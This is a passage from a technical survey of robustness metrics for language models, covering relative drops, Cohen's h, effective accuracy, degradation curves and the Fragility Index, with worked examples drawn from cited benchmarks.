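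This objection applies to the problem-by-problem version. *PromptRobust* adds up the scores over the whole dataset before dividing, so its formula fails only when the total clean score is zero. Both versions weight gains and losses unequally.

A misprinted formula can mislead readers more than either flaw. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* describes an ordinary relative drop, but its printed formula divides the original score by the perturbed one. For Model A, that gives 1 − 90/81, or −11%, which looks like an improvement.

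Ackerman and colleagues instead use Cohen's h, calculated for each problem and divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. They subtract in the opposite order, clean from shifted, so a loss is negative. The index has a value for every pair of scores, and reversing a change reverses only the sign. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives 0.5. They also average the absolute values, so gains and losses can't cancel out.

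The signed and absolute averages can be quite different. Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 37% to 33%. Its signed average was −0.04, which is very small on their scale, but its absolute average was 0.15. Many answers had changed, but improvements partly offset the declines, so the overall drop was modest.

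Their metric has its own weakness when each problem has only a few variants. Suppose a model solves a seed problem that has five variants. The first failed variant changes the metric by 0.295 and the second by only 0.141, because Cohen's h stretches the scale near 100%. This stretching makes sense for comparing two large samples, but it is less clear why a user should mind the first failure about twice as much as the second.

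### Measures that use several variants per problem

Averaging over variants hides whether a model fails the same problems every time or different ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UGMathBench*, measure this with 5,062 undergraduate mathematics problems from a university's homework system. Each comes in three versions with different numbers, and none of the three is the original, so there is no clean score. They calculate four quantities:

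- **Average accuracy:** the mean score over the three versions.
- **Effective accuracy:** the share of problems that the model solves in all three versions.
- **Reasoning gap:** average accuracy minus effective accuracy.
- **Robustness efficiency:** the reasoning gap divided by effective accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better.

Three of the 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored as follows:

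| | Average accuracy | Effective accuracy | Reasoning gap | Robustness efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.00% | 56.30% | 11.70 points | 20.78% |
| GPT-4o | 60.37% | 49.94% | 10.43 points | 20.89% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5.80% | 1.96% | 3.85 points | 196.6% |

DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the weakest model in the study, had the smallest gap, because it had little accuracy to lose, and the worst ratio. Effective accuracy is easier to interpret than the gap or the ratio. A student who uses o1-mini can expect it to solve 56% of these problems whichever of the three versions comes up.

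Adding another version of each problem can only lower effective accuracy or leave it unchanged. A model with an independent 97% chance of solving each version would solve every version of 91% of problems if each problem had 3 versions, but only 48% if each had 24. Effective accuracies are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of versions.

Some measures capture only how consistent a model's answers are. The main one in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* is the share of problems on which the output is the same under all 24 combinations of wording, examples, noise and sampling settings. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. The paper also cites results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which defines robustness as one minus the average range of a problem's scores. On ToRR's finance questions, Llama 3.1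 8B solved 4% and had the highest robustness of 14 models, at 0.63. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 47% and had a robustness of 0.59. Such measures need to be reported with accuracy because a model can score well by failing consistently.

Another option is to measure the drop only on tasks that the model solved before the change. *XYEval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents follow misleading advice, calculates a relative drop using only the tasks that a model solved without the advice. If the model had already failed a task, the failure cannot be attributed to the advice.

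*GSM-Plus* reports that GPT-4 solved both the seed problem and the variant in 81.54% of pairs, and LLaMA-2-7B did so in 3.97%. Dividing each share by the model's clean score and subtracting the result from 1 gives the drop on problems the model originally solved, which is 13% for GPT-4 and 70% for LLaMA-2-7B. The ordinary relative drops are lower, at 8% and 39%, because each model also solved some variants of problems it had originally failed.

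A solved-only drop, measured only on the problems a model solved in the clean test, counts losses and ignores gains, so it includes random variation as well as any effect of the shift. A model with an 80% chance of solving every problem would, on average, fail 20% of its solved problems on a second run of the same test.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Refused, empty and garbled answers should count as wrong and stay in the total. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 seed problems, but on the 100 variants it refuses 40 and solves 54 of the other 60. Leaving out the refusals gives 54/60, or 90%, and no drop. Counting them as wrong gives 54% and a drop of 36 points, which is what a user would experience. Osmanli and colleagues follow this rule because models that stop giving usable answers under harder conditions would otherwise score too high.

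The number of refusals still belongs beside the score, and on a deliberately unanswerable variant a refusal counts as a success.

Refusals also invalidate the correction for guessing, which assumes that a model picks an option at random when it can't solve a problem. If a model scores 90% on the clean version of a four-option test and 0% on the shifted version because it refuses every question, its corrected retained fraction is −38%, below the supposed minimum of zero.

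Singh and colleagues found that rule-based scoring programs sometimes missed valid answers, so they added a language model as a second judge. If a perturbation changes how a model formats its answers, a strict program will mark correct answers wrong, and the score will fall even if the model's mathematics is no worse. The same scoring method should grade the seed problems and the variants, and someone should read a sample of the answers it rejects.

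### Which formula suits which question

| Question | Suitable formula |
|---|---|
| How many more failures per hundred problems will users see? | Drop |
| What share of the model's successes will remain? | Retained fraction, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests |
| How much more work will there be for the people who fix its errors? | Error ratio |
| Which model changed more, if right and wrong answers matter equally? | Fall in log-odds, or Cohen's h if a score is 0% or 100% |
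| Will the model solve a problem whichever version comes up? | Share of problems solved in every version |
| Which existing abilities did the change break? | Solved-only relative drop, compared with a rerun of the unchanged test |

For a published comparison not aimed at a particular user, the drop is the best default, printed with the clean and shifted scores so that readers can calculate the other two-score indices. Effective robustness measures whether a loss is unusual for a model with that clean score, which none of these formulas shows.

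## Grading the size of the change and reading the degradation curve

The formulas in the previous section need only one clean score and one shifted score. Evaluators who test a model at several severities can draw a degradation curve, which plots accuracy against severity. The curve can show whether a model loses most of its accuracy after the first few typos or keeps most of it until the text is almost unreadable. Its shape depends on the severity scale, and each scale in use leaves out something that makes problems harder.

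### Number of edits

The simplest way to grade the size of a change is to count the edits. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added increasing numbers of typos, spaces, line breaks and quotation marks to benchmark questions, then tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. Spaces and line breaks did little harm, and scores sometimes rose as well as fell. Quotation marks caused sharp drops, but only when many were added.

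A count weights all these edits equally, but models differ in which kind harms them more. For each kind of edit, Romanou and colleagues took the largest drop it caused on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the six. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, lost 6.5 points to word-level edits, such as typos, and 1.9 to padding with stray characters. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, lost 9.4 points to word-level edits and 21.6 to padding, so no single ranking of these edits by severity fits both models.

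When Romanou and colleagues applied two kinds of edit in a row to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than after any single edit. The size of the fall also depended on the order of the edits.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents on tasks such as booking flights and grades the changes to those tasks with a weighted count. Each kind of edit has a weight, and the perturbation level ε is the sum of the weights of the edits applied. Level 0.1 stands for light changes, such as synonyms and new date formats. Level 0.2 adds paraphrases, distracting details and corrections in the middle of a request. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, completed 96.9% of tasks at level 0 and 88.1% at level 0.2, with the steepest fall between levels 0 and 0.1. Weights let a scale treat a paraphrase as a bigger change than a synonym, but their sum doesn't depend on the order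 of the edits, so it misses the order effect in *Brittlebench*.

### Share of the text changed

Golsefid measures the share of the character sequence that changed. The original problem about Mia's pens happens to be exactly 100 characters long, so the arithmetic is easy:

| Change to Mia's problem | Share changed |
|---|---|
| Replace "4 pens" with "5 pens" | 0.01 |
| Add "Ignore the question and add the numbers." at the end | 0.17 |
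| Add 300 characters of harmless background at the end | 0.60 |

The harmless padding gets the highest severity, and the only edit that changes the correct answer (from 8 dollars to 5) gets the lowest.

Even when the length of the text stays fixed, a small share of misleading material can do most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, gave models a question, one passage containing the answer, and many passages without it. Some of those were filler or random text, while others were on the topic of the question and therefore misleading. The researchers varied the misleading share from 0% to 100% and calculated a "drop ratio":

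drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If accuracy fell in a straight line, the ratio would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, it was 0.58 on one set of questions, so more than half of the total loss came from the first tenth of the misleading passages. A study that tested only at 0%, 50% and 100% misleading passages would not have shown this early drop.

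Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. The weights have a fixed total, so attention that goes to a misleading passage is lost to the others. In a very long text, the attention left for the answer passage is roughly proportional to

1 / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

where *p* is the misleading share and *r* is how many times more attention a misleading passage attracts than a filler passage. Suppose *r* is 20. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 cuts the attention on the answer to 34% of its starting value, and raising *p* to 1 cuts it to 5%. About 70% of the lost attention therefore disappears in the first tenth of the scale. Accuracy need not follow attention exactly, and the drop ratio varied between models and datasets. In some cases the first tenth of misleading passages did no harm at all.

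A smaller experiment also found that the kind of added text mattered more than its amount. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a retrieval test with 50 distracting passages, which varied how many of them were easy to confuse with the right one. The model answered correctly in 5 of 15 trials when two passages were confusable, in 1 of 15 when five were, and in none when all fifty were.

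Measures of meaning and naturalness are also incomplete. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) examined systems that search for documents before answering, and found that neither similarity in meaning nor perplexity fully explained the losses in performance. Questions reworded by a language model had lower perplexity than the originals, so they were more natural by this measure, while typos raised perplexity.

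### Distance between sets of prompts

A variant has a seed problem to compare it with, but next year's user requests do not. For those, researchers measure the distance between two whole collections. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum present a test of such distances called LENS. It uses WildChat, a public collection of requests that people sent to OpenAI's models. The test has four steps:

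1. Divide the requests by time, by user group (how early people joined and how heavily they used the service), or by location.
2. Train one copy of a small model on requests and answers from one part of the data, such as the requests from Tokyo.
3. Train a second copy, the "oracle", on data like the test requests, such as other requests from California if the test requests come from California.
4. Give both copies 100 test requests, and have GPT-4o judge which copy gives the better answer to each.

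The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the copy without the matching training data loses. Seegmiller and Preum ran 192 such settings with three base models from 2024. They measured distance with perplexity; the likelihood that a new prompt is representative of the old collection; BLEU, which counts shared word sequences; and MAUVE, which compares how two collections are spread over a map of meanings. A MAUVE score near 1 means the collections are very similar.

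| Collections compared | Average MAUVE | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| User groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Locations | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

In the time comparisons, distance and loss rate both tended to grow as the gap between training and test lengthened. Across different kinds of shift, distance was a poor guide to loss rate. The user groups were closer together than the time periods on all four measures, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. On perplexity, the user groups were even closer together than random samples. The same MAUVE score can also occur with very different loss rates. The score between Tokyo and California was 0.54, the same as the average across time, but the loss rate between Tokyo and California was 77%.

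The test's design may explain part of this mismatch. In the time comparisons, both copies learned from requests from the same early months, and only the oracle also learned from later ones. In the user-group comparisons, the two copies learned from different groups. The loss rate also counts lost comparisons rather than measuring a drop in accuracy. A loss rate of 44%, with 37% wins and 16% ties, means that the copy trained on older requests was only slightly worse than the oracle.

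### Time since training

Researchers can grade the size of a change by time, plotting accuracy against the number of months between a model's training cutoff (the date when its training data end) and the date of the test material. This seems the cleanest scale because dates have a natural unit, but the result depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) compares two sets of questions made from the same scientific papers. Most models did worse on papers from after their cutoff when the fill-in-the-blank questions were copied from the text, but not when a language model had written the questions. According to the study, the rewriting made the papers unrecognizable, so having seen them in training gave the models no advantage.

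A cutoff is also an imprecise starting point. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's effective cutoff varies widely between data sources. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that performance on medical guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. It suggests this is because newer guidelines appear less often in training data. If so, the date is partly a proxy for how often the material appeared in training.

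### Checking that a scale tracks difficulty

Researchers can test a severity scale by checking whether performance gets worse as severity rises. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) did this for three severity settings. It tested conventional prediction models on tables of data, not language models, and shifted the training data instead of the test data. For example, its method could select rows from a table of house sales so that floor area seems to affect the price twice as much as it really does. A model trained on those rows would then be tested on ordinary sales. The benchmark contains 200 datasets and about 15,500 shifted training sets, but the check used only the 27 datasets that allowed every setting.

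| Severity setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum share of rows in the biased sample | Losses shrank steadily as the share grew |
| Importance of the distorted column | Distorting the most important columns cost far more than distorting the least important |
| Size of the distortion | No consistent trend |

On tasks that predict a number, distorting a column from the most important group lowered R², the share of variation a model explains, by 0.18 to 0.29. Distorting one from the least important group lowered it by less than 0.07.

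The size of the distortion was an unreliable setting, probably because changing one column's apparent effect also changed the others. On the tasks that predict a category, the effects of the untouched columns typically changed by more than 100% of their original size, so the researchers could set the distortion of one column but not the total shift. Changing the share of rows can also change the amount of data to learn from. When the share is smaller, some of the loss may come from having fewer rows rather than from bias in the selection.

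A simple check for any graded test is to look for scores that improve as the change becomes more severe. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, flags every case in which success rises from one severity level to the next. As camera shake increased over three levels, the success rate of the model AVA-VLA fell from 63.0% to 56.5% and then to 27.0%. With a distracting object in the scene, it fell from 67.5% to 66.0% and then rose to 70.5%. *LIBERO-MOR* doesn't treat a flag as proof that the levels are in the wrong order, which is sensible, since a small rise can be due to chance.

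Another approach is to estimate severity from the results themselves. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, which damages models and leaves the problems alone, fits this formula to many tasks at once:

share of ability kept = exp(−*n* × *h*)

Here *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and *n* is each task's own rate of decline. If a model keeps 80% of its ability on a task with *n* = 1, it keeps 64% on a task with *n* = 2. The formula fits well for short answers. It would be harder to use for changed problems, because it assumes that one number can describe the strength of a disturbance, but whether typos or padding do more harm depends on the model.

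### Why one severity is not enough

A model that does best at one level of severity can do much worse than other models at the next. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with image classifiers, which are now historical. The researchers added ten increasing levels of noise to pictures of handwritten digits and trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy pictures. For each training method, the table shows the average of the three networks that did best at level 4.

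| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Standard training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 and more than 10 points behind it at level 6. Such gaps were smaller with larger networks but did not disappear. ResNet-50 networks scored 97.4% with standard training and 97.8% with a method called SD at level 4, but 54.8% and 76.5% at level 6.

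Li and colleagues suggest that models trained the standard way relied on small local details of the digits, which the noise destroyed. On clean pictures those details worked as well as the overall shape of the digit, so the clean score didn't reveal the weakness. The experiment shows why a result at one severity is a poor guide to the result at the next, though it doesn't show that language models behave the same way.

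### Indices taken from a curve

The scores below are invented. They describe two models at four severities, with severity measured as the share of text changed.

| Text changed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Model D | 90% | 89% | 86% | 68% | 60% |

Model C loses accuracy early and then levels off. Model D barely changes at first and then falls steeply. Four indices summarize such curves.

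The slope is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the points. To calculate it, multiply each score by its severity's distance from the middle severity (20%), add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances. For Model C:

(−20 × 90 − 10 × 82 + 0 × 78 + 10 × 76 + 20 × 74) / 1,000 = −0.38

Model C therefore loses an average of 0.38 points for every 1% of text changed. (The Fragility Index of Cui and colleagues uses a worst-case rate instead of an average one.)

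The area under the curve, divided by the width of the severity range, is the average accuracy over that range. Averaging each pair of neighboring scores for Model C gives 86, 80, 77 and 75, whose mean is 79.5%.

The collapse point is the lowest severity at which accuracy falls below a set fraction of the clean score. If the fraction is 80%, the threshold for both models is 72%. Model C never falls below it, and Model D first does when 30% of the text has changed.

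Magnitude-weighted stability, which Golsefid calls Stability, is an average accuracy in which each test counts in proportion to the size of its change. If every severity has the same number of tests, Model C's stability is

(0.1 × 82 + 0.2 × 78 + 0.3 × 76 + 0.4 × 74) / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 76.2%

| Index | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, in points per 1% of text changed | −0.38 | −0.81 |
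| Area, as average accuracy | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Collapse point at 80% of clean score | None | 30% changed |
| Collapse point at 90% of clean score | 20% changed | 30% changed |
| Stability | 76.2% | 70.5% |

The areas are equal, but only Model D collapses at the 80% threshold. Raising the threshold to 90% makes Model C collapse first. Model D is the better choice for someone who expects only light edits, because it is ahead at 10% and 20%, even though its slope and stability are worse. None of the indices shows that the curves cross, so a report should include the curves as well.

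The slope and the area also depend on the distances between the severities. If a different measure of severity placed the same four tests at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, Model C's average accuracy over the range would be 77.5% and Model D's 73.4%, although no answer had changed. A collapse point depends only on the order of the levels, so it is safer for levels with no measured distance between them. However, it does not reflect anything after the first crossing, including any recovery.

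Gupta's study shows two ways curve indices can go wrong in practice. Its "surface volume" extends an area to more dimensions, and its formula covers perturbation levels from 0 to 1. The experiments stopped at 0.2, so the reported values cannot be the full volume. The study also measures how performance falls as software tools fail more often. One type of agent's success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points as the fault level rose from 0 to 0.2, a slope of about −0.38 per unit when success is written as a fraction. The paper reports that number as the loss per 0.1, which makes the slope ten times too steep.

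### Golsefid's graded test

Golsefid's 2026 study applies several of these ideas. It sorts 4,473 checked variants of 100 seed problems into seven families with five levels each. For most families, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed. If the target was level 3 but the generator produced a level 2 change, the variant counts as level 2.

Four models answered every variant, and answered each seed problem three times. Their clean scores on the seed problems were 98% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 89% for its GPT-4o mini, 94% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight Microsoft model. The table gives the collapse points at 80% of each model's clean score.

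| Family | Variants | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 573 | None | None | None | None |
| Typos and noise | 751 | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Formatting | 818 | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | 605 | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Longer background | 737 | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | 600 | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
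| Unanswerable questions | 389 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

The table shows differences between models that a single average would hide. GPT-4o mini had a higher clean score than Phi-4-mini, but irrelevant sentences and longer background made only GPT-4o mini collapse. Typos made only Phi-4-mini collapse. No model collapsed under paraphrasing or new formatting, but all four eventually collapsed under conflicting instructions.

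A relative threshold is lower for a weaker model. To avoid collapse, o4-mini had to stay above about 78%, while Phi-4-mini only had to stay above 58%. So "None" for Phi-4-mini means that it kept most of a modest ability, not that it did well.

Stability also has to be read alongside the clean score, because it measures accuracy rather than loss of accuracy. With longer background, Phi-4-mini's stability was 0.78, above its clean score of 0.72, while GPT-4o mini's was 0.65, below its clean score of 0.89. The weights cause a further problem for conflicting instructions. More forceful instructions are assigned a higher level, but those that change more characters get more weight in the average. A long, mild suggestion can therefore count for more than a short fake command from an administrator.

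### A cliff that comes from the mix of tests

Golsefid also pools all seven families into one curve per model. All four curves drop sharply at level 5, where the impossible-premise questions first appear. Gemini 2.5 Flash ends at 46% and the two weaker models at 41%, compared with 65% for o4-mini.

The prompt told models not to invent an answer to unanswerable questions. The share they correctly refused or flagged varied greatly between the family's five unranked categories:

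| Level | Kind of unanswerable question | Correctly refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing information | 92–95% |
| 2 | Fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| 3 | A value that nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | A made-up entity | 33–67% |
| 5 | An impossible premise | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

A problem with an impossible premise might have Mia give away 10 of her 4 pens. Most models did the arithmetic anyway. If Golsefid had listed impossible premises first, the family's collapse point would have been level 1 for every model, and the sharp drop in the pooled curve would also have moved.

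A change in the mix of questions can create a cliff by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves 95 of 100 ordinary variants at level 4. Level 5 has 70 ordinary variants and 30 impossible questions. The model again solves 95% of the ordinary variants, but it flags only 5% of the impossible questions. Its pooled accuracy falls from 95% to 68%, although the ordinary variants are no harder for it.

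Golsefid attributes the plunge to the impossible questions, and the published scores put a rough limit on how much of it those questions can explain. All four models answered the same tests, and o4-mini scored 65% at level 5. Even if it solved every other test, impossible questions made up at most about 38% of that level. That share would account for all of o4-mini's fall from its clean score and about two thirds of the falls of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Conflicting instructions probably explain much of the rest for those two models, which had also collapsed in that family by level 5.

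The explanation does not work for Phi-4-mini. It scored 47% on the impossible questions and 41% on level 5 as a whole, so leaving those questions out would lower its level 5 score further. Most of its fall must come from the other families.

Plotting a separate curve for each family avoids the problem. If evaluators also want a pooled curve, they should keep each family's share of the tests the same at every level and leave out families whose levels are only categories.

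## The largest loss a shift of given size could cause

A degradation curve covers only the changes that were tested. A school that buys a homework helper doesn't know next year's mix of problems, so it may want a limit on how badly the model could do under any mix. Evaluators can calculate this limit from a single test if they know the model's error rate on each type of problem. The calculation assumes that those error rates stay the same when the mix changes.

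### The worst mix of three problem types

Suppose a test of word problems contains three types, on which Model E has these invented error rates:

| Type | Share of test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 50% | 5% |
| Two-step | 30% | 10% |
| Longer | 20% | 40% |

The average error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 13.5%. The school will accept an average error of up to 20%, which is the target.

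The simplest measure of the size of a shift is total variation distance, the share of the test that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each problem type's old and new shares. A mix of 40% one-step, 30% two-step and 30% longer problems is at a distance of 0.1 from the original.

A shift of a given size does the most harm when it replaces one-step problems with longer ones, because each such swap adds 0.35 expected errors. Once half the test has changed, no one-step problems remain, and the next most harmful swap is to replace two-step problems, which adds 0.30 expected errors each time. At a distance of 0.8, only problems with more than two steps are left.

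| Distance | Worst mix (one-step / two-step / longer) | Worst average error | 20% + 0.25 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 0 / 30 / 70 | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

### The Fragility Index

The last column of the table is a straight line that the worst error never exceeds. The Fragility Index is the slope of the flattest such line that starts at the target. In symbols, it is the smallest k, zero or more, for which

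expected loss under Q ≤ target + k × distance(Q, P)

for every possible mix Q, where P is the mix in the test. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the expected loss is the average error.

Subtracting the target from the worst loss at each distance and dividing by that distance gives a ratio, and k is the largest of these ratios. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) writes the problem in this form. For Model E, the ratio is (0.31 − 0.20) / 0.5 = 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, and (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.25 at a distance of 0.8. No other distance gives a larger ratio, so k is 0.25. The limit on the average error therefore starts at the target and rises by 2.5 percentage points for every tenth of the test that changes.

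Model F gets 13.5% of problems wrong on every type. Its average error rate is the same as Model E's, but changing the mix of types cannot raise it, so its k is 0. An ordinary test score would not distinguish the two models, and the slope of a measured curve might not either.

The inequality comes from robust satisficing, a planning method that Long, Sim and Zhou (2022) introduced in *Robust Satisficing*. A planner who has only past data, such as last year's demand for a product, sets an acceptable cost and then picks the decision with the smallest k. In the older method, robust optimization, the planner fixes the size of the largest plausible shift and then minimizes the worst loss within that limit. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses the older method to choose prompts for language models.

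Long and colleagues argue that a target is easier to choose than a shift size because a target is in the same units as the cost. They also describe a case where robust optimization, the older method, leads to a strange decision. A company with many locations can order stock in advance for 1 per unit or in an emergency for 2. If the planner assumes a fairly low limit on total demand, robust optimization leads the company to order nothing in advance, because in the worst case the demand appears at locations without stock. Robust satisficing always leads it to order some stock in advance and spread it across locations.

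Cui and colleagues turned k into a score for classifiers called the Fragility Index. Their loss is the ranking error, the score a classifier gives to a negative case minus the score it gives to a positive one. In their example, two classifiers each judge two positive and two negative cases. Each ranks one negative case above a positive one, and both have an accuracy of 75%. The index is 0.073 for the classifier that gives the misranked negative case a probability of 0.7, and 0.163 for the one that gives it 0.8, because the second makes its mistake with higher confidence.

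Using the index on a language model's right or wrong answers is therefore an adaptation. Cui and colleagues note that their framework also works with a loss of 0 or 1, but they leave language models to future work. The adapted version treats confident and hesitant mistakes alike, but merely making a model sound less sure can't improve its score. When Cui and colleagues moved a perfectly calibrated classifier's probabilities halfway toward 0.5, the original index fell from 0.146 to 0.073, even though the classifier's accuracy had not changed and its probabilities had become less accurate.

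Researchers can also train a model to have a low k. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* does this for neural networks and reports better results on minority groups and on the worst-performing group, with no loss of overall accuracy. The experiments used image and tabular data.

### The smallest harmful shift

A companion measure gives the size of the smallest shift that pushes the loss past a target, so a higher value is better. Model E's average error is 6.5 points below the target, and replacing one-step problems with longer ones adds 35 points per unit of distance. The smallest harmful shift is therefore 0.065 / 0.35, or about 0.19. At that distance, the mix is roughly 31% one-step, 30% two-step and 39% longer problems. Model F's error never crosses the target.

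Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this quantity stability. They compare it to a check on the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers calculated how strong a hidden cause, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have to be to account for the link on its own, and found that it would have to be implausibly strong. Similarly, a user can judge whether the mix that would push a model past the limit could ever occur. The school would judge whether longer problems could rise from 20% of homework to 39%.

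Namkoong and colleagues measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum, over all problem types, of the new share times the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one. Multiplying each type's old share by e raised to the power λ × error rate, then rescaling the shares to add up to 1, gives the nearest harmful mix by this measure. For Model E, λ = 2.88 brings the average error to 20%. The resulting mix is about 36% one-step, 25% two-step and 39% longer problems, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.10.

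*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) puts the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is e raised to the power of minus the KL divergence of the smallest shift that brings a statistic to zero, so a value near 1 means that a small shift is enough. If the statistic is Model E's average error minus 20%, the s-value is about 0.9. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning, but they base that threshold on experience and say that it should depend on how much change one expects.

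Group size is easier to explain to a non-specialist. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) looks for the size above which every group of cases gets acceptable results. If the limit on average error is 20%, that size is about 57% of the test for Model E. A group this large that contains all the longer and two-step problems must also contain enough one-step problems to bring its average error down to 20%.

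The Fragility Index and the smallest harmful shift can rank models differently. Model G below has error rates of 15%, 20% and 25% on the three types.

| | Average error | Fragility Index k | Smallest harmful shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 13.5% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Model F | 13.5% | 0 | None |
| Model G | 18.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Model G's error starts closer to the target, so a smaller shift pushes it past the target. But its error cannot exceed 25%, while Model E's can reach 40%. The smallest harmful shift is more useful to someone who expects a modest change and has a firm limit on error. The Fragility Index is more useful when the mix of problems could change drastically.

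### Choosing the target

Both measures depend heavily on the target. For Model E, they vary as follows:

| Target error | Fragility Index k | Smallest harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Infinite | Already over the target |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0 | None |

At 10%, the model misses the target before anything changes, so no k can satisfy the inequality at a distance of zero. The resulting infinite value is a sensible warning about one model, but it can't be used to rank several models that miss the target, because they all receive it.

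Long and colleagues suggest setting the target in proportion to the best result on the existing data, and Cui and colleagues mention a similar option for classifiers. A target of one and a half times each model's own average error would keep every k finite. But it would also give a weaker model a looser target, as a collapse point set relative to the clean score does, and the weaker model could get the lower k for that reason alone. When a user has a fixed tolerance for errors, all the models should be measured against the same target.

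### Choosing the distance

Total variation counts changing a one-step problem into a two-step one the same as changing it into a much longer one. Wasserstein distance instead weights each replacement by how far the problem moves. Suppose that neighboring types are a distance of 1 apart, and that one-step problems are a distance of 2 from longer ones. The smallest harmful shift by this measure then replaces two-step problems with longer ones and leaves the one-step problems unchanged.

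| Distance used for Model E | Fragility Index k | Smallest harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein, with the costs above | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The answers are the same in all three rows, so both measures, like any rate, have to be reported with their scale.

The KL divergence requires no decision about which types are close to each other, and it is easy to compute. For a fixed set of types, k is the solution of

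k × ln(average of e^(error rate / k)) = target

where the average gives each type its share of the test. Wasserstein distance is more realistic if the costs are right, but for word problems somebody has to invent them. Total variation is the easiest to explain, and for a school deciding between two models that is probably worth more than the extra realism.

### How the grouping changes the result

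The choice of problem types matters even more than the choice of distance. Suppose half of the longer problems involve fractions. Model E fails 70% of those and 10% of the rest, so its error rate on longer problems is still 40%. The table shows how the grouping changes both measures under total variation, with the target at 20%.

| How evaluators group the problems | Fragility Index k | Smallest harmful shift |
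|---|---|---|
| All problems together | 0 | None |
| Three types | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Four types, with fractions separate | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Every problem separately, one answer each | 0.92 | 0.065 |

In the last row, the worst mix contains only problems that the model got wrong, so the error is 100%. Any model with a 13.5% average error, including Model F, would get the same two numbers, so the index adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy. This happens whenever each problem has a single right-or-wrong result and any weighting of the problems is allowed. An index for language models therefore needs groups of problems large enough to have meaningful error rates. The groups should also be ones whose shares could change in practice, such as syllabus topics or problem lengths.

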